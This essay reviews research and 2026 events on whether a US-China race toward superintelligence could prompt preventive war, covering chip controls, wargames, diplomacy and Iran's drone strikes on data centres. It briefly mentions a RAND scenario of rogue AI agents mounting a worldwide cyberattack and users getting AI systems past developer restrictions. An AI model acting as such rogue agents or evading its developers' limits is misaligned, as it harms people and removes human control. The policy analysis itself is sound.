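Many advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if this is true, racing is self-defeating, because a rival that puts its own survival first has good reason to fight before the race is over. They also expect a race to weaken liberal democracy and increase the risk that people lose control of the AI.

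Katzke and Futerman describe the competition as a trust dilemma, in which each country does best if both hold back but races if it fears that the other will. The worse losing the race seems, the more confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone is worth 3, racing against each other is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. If holding back alone were catastrophic, worth −4, the country would need to be more than 83 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

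In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon questions whether losing would be so bad. To overturn nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Even a perfect missile shield might not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into cities, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes. Russia has already worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, countries could move them to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. A general could also choose between plans of attack by tossing a coin, which no AI could predict.

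Fearon uses North Korea to show that economic size matters little against a nuclear power. North Korea's population is about 7 percent of America's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If AGI made the American economy ten times larger, invading North Korea would be no safer. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, in which size and strength count, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the dispute.

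On this view, a country could lose the race to AGI and still be safe from conquest, so it would have no good reason to start a war over AGI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* supports part of this argument. It describes the battlefield benefits of AGI as uncertain and easy to overstate, because modern armies adapt to their enemies. Policymakers who accepted this would have less reason to race in secret or to attack early.

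Fearon acknowledges some dangers. A country with AGI might find it easier to seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival did not consider vital. For example, China could use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. And if AGI made a nuclear first strike even slightly more likely to succeed, each side might be quicker to attack in a severe crisis. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

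He is impatient with arguments that assume superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow. If that were true, no policy could protect anyone, and the only rational course would be to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get such powers first would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People had trouble imagining viruses before modern medicine, for instance. They suggest that humans trying to work out how a superintelligence might defeat nuclear weapons could be like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike is likely.

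Fearon's argument is also stronger for invasion than for other kinds of loss. Delaney counts China as almost completely disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or the country stops being a great power. Nuclear weapons could keep foreign troops out of Beijing without preventing either outcome. Leaders who cared as much about their party or their country's rank as about the country's survival might therefore still see losing the race as intolerable.

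### What do leaders believe now?

Even if Fearon is right, leaders will act on what they believe, so Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military power of AGI when its rival feels insecure. The US government would struggle to follow this advice, because AI companies get much more attention on the subject and attract investors by promising dramatic results.

Import AI points out that officials who understand how powerful AI might become are better able to prepare for it but may also be more willing to attack. The newsletter doesn't treat it as settled that officials should be told anyway, though most people would say they should.

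Rendall and colleagues expect leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction to be complacent, but that complacency might end abruptly. They think leaders would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at explosive speed. A government that had ignored the subject until then would have few plans and little time to make them.

Leaders in China and the United States seem to view the AI competition differently. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect to suffer a profound disadvantage soon. They think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Trump, by contrast, has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If these statements reflect what leaders think, the United States is both ahead and expects more from winning. This makes an American attack to preserve its lead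 somewhat easier to imagine than a Chinese attack to prevent an American lead, though a single breakthrough could quickly change Chinese leaders' minds.

Fear could also lead a government to do something dangerous short of attacking. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker nuclear power that was falling behind might let computers decide when to launch its weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as "dead hand", to make sure it could retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. Such a system might discourage a surprise attack, but it would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

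### Planning to stop China

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, a study of how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. Stokes considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases might blur together, since nobody may be able to tell exactly when AGI arrives.

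Stokes doesn't think AGI would automatically make either the United States or China dominant. Its owner would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and sometimes this might not work or might take more resources than the result was worth. He also finds that AGI is rising on the Chinese government's list of priorities but is not the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley.

Even so, Stokes writes that in some circumstances the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including before China has built one. Officials would have to decide which sites to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. Press coverage highlighted this passage, and William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, also warned about the danger of such strikes. Bombing a data centre seemed less far-fetched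 by then, because Iran had attacked several in the Gulf that March.

The nine recommendations in the study's summary do not include strikes. CNAS does recommend a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might try to keep China from getting AGI. It also recommends that the government track the resources going into AGI, talk to China about it, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Preparing to steal AGI could make a strike less tempting, because the United States would have another way to recover if it lost the race.

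An exercise might show American officials how little an attack would achieve, but Chinese officials could see it as a rehearsal. Testing negotiation, theft and waiting as well as military options would make the exercise more useful to American officials and probably somewhat less alarming to Chinese ones.

RAND already runs exercises on related questions. Its Day After AGI series puts participants in an imaginary White House meeting, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser. Predd and colleagues design each scenario as both an immediate crisis and a possible step towards a future transformed by AI. Some participants in the earlier exercises became more aggressive because they believed AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. The RAND study of preventive attack also identifies this belief as most dangerous.

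In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, Predd and colleagues asked participants to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants found they needed to know who or what was responsible before they could decide how to deal with other countries. A real government might have to act before it knew, and if it mistook a rogue AI's attack for a Chinese one, it could start a war with a country the AI had also attacked.

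Nobody can calculate the odds of a war from wargames, because the designers choose which crisis the players face. Wargames are more useful for learning what officials would want to know and how officials' assumptions affect their advice.

### What could a leading state offer?

Several researchers have proposed ways to make a preventive attack less tempting. Mueller sorts the possible measures into three approaches: protecting AI projects, threatening retaliation, and reassuring or rewarding a rival that doesn't attack.

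Protection works whether or not the rival trusts anyone, but the target's owner pays for most of it in advance. Companies may resist the expense, and an attacker can choose targets that remain unprotected. Threatening retaliation may look cheaper for the United States, which already maintains a large military, but it does little to deter a rival that expects to keep its attack secret. Mueller notes that a state could make its threats more believable by placing likely targets near cities, where an attack would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing data centres away from cities, because they want any attack to stay limited.

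Reassurance could include joint research, sharing technology, or letting outsiders see what AI projects are doing. But it can conflict with protection. A country can't hide and fortify its data centres while also leaving them exposed to show that it doesn't plan to dominate others, and technology it shares may help a rival attack. Mueller adds that reputations change slowly. Racing hard makes a country look more threatening, but slowing down may not make it look much safer.

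In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the hardest kind of reassurance. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. The table compares this kind of reassurance with three other proposals.

| Proposal | What the leading state gives up | What a rival has to believe |
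|---|---|---|
| Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy | The aim of winning the race, and the cost of protecting its AI industry | Very little, since protection doesn't depend on trust |
| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | The option of attacking a rival's AI projects | That the state would keep its pledge in a crisis |
| Shared technology and openness, from Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues | Some secrets and part of its lead | That the sharing would continue |
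| Patell and Guest's strategy of restraint | The ability or freedom to threaten other countries' survival | That the state would keep its word when nobody could punish it for breaking it |

The Rideout strategy requires the least trust, but China might still suspect that the United States would use its new counters to AI-enabled forces in an attack. The strategy also includes no promise to China about how the United States would behave if it got AGI first.

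Under Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence, prepare its society for AI-related attacks and accidents, and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr sees the promises as a basis for further steps but doubts they could solve the problem alone. The plan suits the gradual progress he expects, in which neither country would face a sudden and complete defeat.

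A country that was comfortably ahead would give up little by promising not to attack, but the promise would also matter least then. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the country would be more tempted to attack when its monopoly was about to end, and by then the promise might be years old. Continued investment could also cause trouble, because a country trying to keep up with its rival looks much like one trying to win.

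### Could anyone believe a promise of restraint?

Breaking a public promise damages a government's reputation, which usually gives the promise some force. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because a country that dominated the world might care little about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

Spending money to show good intentions wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 10 to any American government, and an aggressive government would gain another 50 by dominating China later. A peaceful government would pay up to 10 to reassure China, but an aggressive one would pay the same, because it would gain 60 if China believed it. Chinese leaders would therefore learn nothing from the payment.

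They would learn more from a payment that depended on later behaviour. Patell and Guest discuss putting assets in escrow, which the United States would get back only if it kept its promise. In this example, the assets would have to be worth more than 50. Someone would also have to hold them where even a dominant United States could not seize them, and it is hard to think of a bank that could.

A government's intentions can also change. A president might sincerely intend restraint but lose the next election, or come to enjoy the new power. Regular diplomacy can help show whether a government's aims are changing, but leaders can easily say things they don't mean, and what they say before they have such power may not predict what they do afterwards.

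American promises about AI are harder to believe when private companies develop it. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military analysts saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. If Chinese leaders view other companies' work in the same way, a promise by the US government will reassure them only if the government seems able to control what the companies do.

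Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make aggression impossible, such as building AI that would refuse to help threaten another country's survival, whoever gave the order. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the website LessWrong, calls such an AI "a strong antidote" to one country's dominance. As a modest first step, the United States could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave.

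A guarantee of this kind is still far off. Users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. China would also need to know that nobody had removed the restriction, and that the United States had no secret system without it. An AI that refused to design a weapon might still make a scientific discovery that human engineers could turn into one. The AI would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same restriction. If every later system kept the restriction, people might be unable to correct a mistake in it.

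Patell and Guest argue that the United States may not need to offer a perfect guarantee of restraint. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can bring total dominance, that the United States will get such AI first, or that the United States would use it to destroy China. If they gave each of these a 50 percent chance, they would see a 12.5 percent danger of destruction. If American restraint lowered the third probability to 20 percent, the danger would fall to 5 percent, which might be too low to justify risking a nuclear war. The restraint would also need to last only until China caught up or found some other protection.

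Patell and Guest accept that this becomes much harder if Chinese leaders are sure that superintelligence works and that the United States is about to have it. The same measures would then leave them facing a 20 percent danger. To bring that back to 5 percent, the United States would have to persuade them that there was only a 5 percent chance it would abuse its power, just when it was about to have more power than any country in history.

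## What have governments done about advanced AI so far?

By December 2026, governments had mostly backed their own AI industries, and the United States had spent four years trying to stop China from getting the best chips. The two countries' leaders began to discuss AI regularly only in 2026. Iran bombed data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but it was already at war. No government has yet had to decide whether to trust a country that has superintelligence.

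| Response | An early step | Main steps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | July 2017: China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030 | American technology companies spend about $670 billion on computing |
| Deny inputs | October 2022: the United States restricts chip sales to China | November: the restrictions reach data centres in other countries |
| Control at home | August 2023: China requires security reviews of public chatbots | June: the United States makes Anthropic withdraw two models |
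| Negotiate | November 2023: 28 countries sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park, England | May to November: Trump and Xi discuss AI at three summits |
| Use force | March 2026: Iran bombs Amazon data centres | April: Iran strikes again in Bahrain |

### Keeping chips from China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost eight weeks later, so the American government was trying to hold China back before most people had used a capable AI system. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said in September that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States now needed "as large of a lead as possible".

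American policy then changed several times. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a version for China that met the new limits, and the government banned that one too in October 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

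President Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much better chip than the existing limits permitted, in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Two CNAS researchers warn in *China's AI Rise* (2026) that these sales threaten one of America's main advantages in AI. The deal is also hard to reconcile with theories of preventive war, because a government that expected a rival's AI to threaten its survival would be unlikely to sell that rival AI chips.

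Chinese companies could also use chips they could not import by renting computing power in data centres outside China. A rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for many sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials feared chips sent there would end up in China.

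The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of about the same speed to train V3, the model on which it based R1. The rule therefore covers projects much smaller than the largest American ones. Data centres that already had such customers had 90 days to get a licence, so by December it was too early to see the rule's effect.

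The earlier controls did make computing power scarcer in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, expected the time between its major releases to double if it lost all access to overseas chips.

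But Chinese laboratories have not fallen far behind. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models. One reason may be distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. CNAS accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models they had no permission to use. Chip controls can't prevent distillation, because it requires access to a finished model and far less computing power than developing a new one. Nobody knows how much better Chinese models would be without the controls.

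### A race run by companies

The US army ran the Manhattan Project, but private companies are running the race for AGI and spending more on it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on computing clusters at about $670 billion, or 2 percent of US economic output. The entire Manhattan Project cost less than 1 percent of US output in 1945. About three-quarters of the world's most powerful AI computing was in the United States in 2025, and Google alone owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

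The American government helps AI companies mainly by clearing obstacles and choosing not to slow them down. In its 2025 AI plan, "Winning the Race", the Trump administration promised faster permits and federal land for data centres. The companies would probably keep competing without this help, because they are competing with each other as well as with China.

China's government has a more direct role. It published a national AI plan in 2017 and set up a chip investment fund worth about $47 billion in 2024. It is less clear whether the government is trying to build AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", and the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it the next month. But the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many everyday tasks. DeepSeek's founder,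 Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI, but he speaks for only one company.

Most of China's published targets are about using AI. A government plan from August 2025 sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at CNAS, says the government is pushing a "diffusion agenda", meaning it wants AI to spread through the economy. Stokes's study for CNAS considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and found some truth in each. It concluded that AGI might never become the main goal of China's AI community.

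China's chip purchases also suggest that it is not putting the race to AGI above all else. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. A government that believed AGI was a year or two away would have a strong reason to buy every chip it could get, while one that expected a longer competition might accept worse chips now so that Washington could not cut off its supply later. Bessent has an interest in making American policy look successful, but low orders are easier to check than a leader's intentions.

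### Control at home

The American government also began to restrain its own companies. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the same kind of power it had been using against China, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October an analysis on the legal website Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

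More of this control may be happening in secret. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes delays them. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

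VandeHei also reports that AI companies alarmed the NSA in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they might with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies agreed.

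*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a similar but slightly narrower New York Times account. The NSA reportedly wanted the two companies to leave any further research to a small team that would work closely with the agency. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The reports rely on unnamed sources, so exactly what the agency asked for is uncertain.

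If the reports are right, the United States held back its own research because it was ahead. This makes sense when a discovery is easy to steal and more useful for attack than for defence. American physicists stopped publishing their work on fission in 1940 for a similar reason. The 2026 request was secret, but newspapers reported it within weeks.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

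Teams led by Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed the channel in New York on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to create a way to contact each other about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that they also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time, saying he was reluctant to add any because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

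CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". American officials now use the term for AI in general, including existing systems, so their "superintelligence" talks with China cover more than superintelligence in the usual sense.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent outlined the American plans. He expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. These alerts might keep one country from mistaking a rogue AI agent's intrusion for deliberate sabotage.

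Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces a report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that does not mention an agreement on military operations. In the report, Xi calls more generally for cooperation on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

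Even Bessent's version would allow a lot of automation, because an officer who approved a computer's list of 500 targets in ten minutes would still be involved in the decision. Neither government has agreed to limit the AI it builds. The promises made so far require no inspections, which probably made them easier to accept.

The chip controls have continued alongside the talks. The rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent was preparing for AI talks with China while his department was tightening controls on it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see the chip restrictions as one of several tests of the improved relationship. A trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January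 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Britain's Manchester Compact

In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered Britain as an impartial mediator for a global deal on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he proposed that the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, adopt a "Manchester Compact". He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human direction.

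Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

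The proposal mostly sets rules for companies. It does not limit computing power or AI capabilities, and it includes no stated consequences for a country that breaks the agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, was due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 met in Miami in December.

In 2023, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI that committed them to little. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The G20 normally works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block or weaken a G20 compact on AI.

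Burnham is also preparing in case an agreement fails or comes too late. His government's budget included another £500 million for testing advanced AI, improving cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A new law would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

### Why Iran bombed data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

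The drones damaged buildings and cut power. Amazon divides its services in the Emirates among three groups of data centres so that customers can keep working if one fails, but two of the three went down. Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payments were among the services disrupted. Iran attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain again on 1 April. At the end of April, Amazon said its Emirati network still could not reliably run customers' applications, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*.

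News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it was attacking data centres that supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations. The American military used Amazon's cloud, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but did not reveal whether the strikes affected its work.

The Guard later also cited retaliation. In April it said it had struck Amazon in Bahrain and another American company, Oracle, in Dubai in response to the killing of Iranians. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* notes that nobody could independently verify the claim. The Guard also claimed a later attack on Amazon in Bahrain as revenge for American strikes on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power station.

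None of these reasons is preventive. Iran did not say it was trying to stop the United States from developing better AI, and damaging three sites in the Gulf could not have done so when most of America's computing power was at home. Iran was also already under attack, so it didn't have to decide whether a data centre was worth starting a war over. A government planning a preventive attack in peacetime would have to accept the harm of a war without knowing what the rival's AI might become.

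The strikes still offer some evidence about what a preventive attack might do. Cheap drones disabled large commercial data centres for weeks, and many of the people affected had nothing to do with the war. An attack aimed only at a rival's AI research could easily affect uninvolved people in the same way.

The war also made it more expensive to build AI in the region. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Before the war, their financial model ranked the Emirates first among ten countries for the profitability of a new data centre, but a long war could push the country down to sixth. Iran has publicly threatened Stargate UAE, a large data centre project for OpenAI. An attack on that site would be closer to an attack on advanced AI itself, though still part of a war that began for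 other reasons.

### Which response came first?

Governments first supported AI, then tried to keep it from each other, and only later talked seriously about its dangers. The order was much the same with the atomic bomb. Britain and the United States began buying up uranium in 1944, when the Manhattan Project was already under way, and offered international control only in 1946. In both cases, Washington restricted supplies, a step that is fairly easy to try and easy to reverse, before it knew how powerful the technology would become.

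Private ownership makes AI harder for governments to control than the atomic bomb was. In 1944 the Allies could buy the uranium, and nobody on their side wanted to sell it to the Soviet Union. Nvidia loses customers when the United States restricts chip sales, which helps explain why the controls have loosened as well as tightened. Truman didn't need to stop a company from selling atomic bombs, because the government owned the laboratories, and in 1946 Congress made nuclear research secret by law. With AI, officials learn about many discoveries only when a company tells them. Clement Attlee went to Washington in November 1945 to discuss the atomic bomb with Truman, whereas Burnham, one of his successors, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about how fast AI was advancing shortly before he proposed the Manchester Compact.

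Diplomacy over AI has been less ambitious than diplomacy over nuclear weapons, but it may have a better chance of lasting. The Baruch Plan would have put the most dangerous nuclear work in every country under an international authority, whereas Trump and Xi have agreed mainly to warn each other about accidents. Both countries already have advanced AI, so neither has to give up a monopoly or abandon its own programme. They also agreed on an emergency channel without first having a crisis as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, although an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship that spring.

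By 1950 senior American officials had talked openly about attacking the Soviet Union. By contrast, the best-known proposals to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI, including those from Hendrycks and colleagues and from CNAS, come from outside government, so they are weak evidence of what governments intend. But a government already sabotaging a rival's AI would try to hide it.
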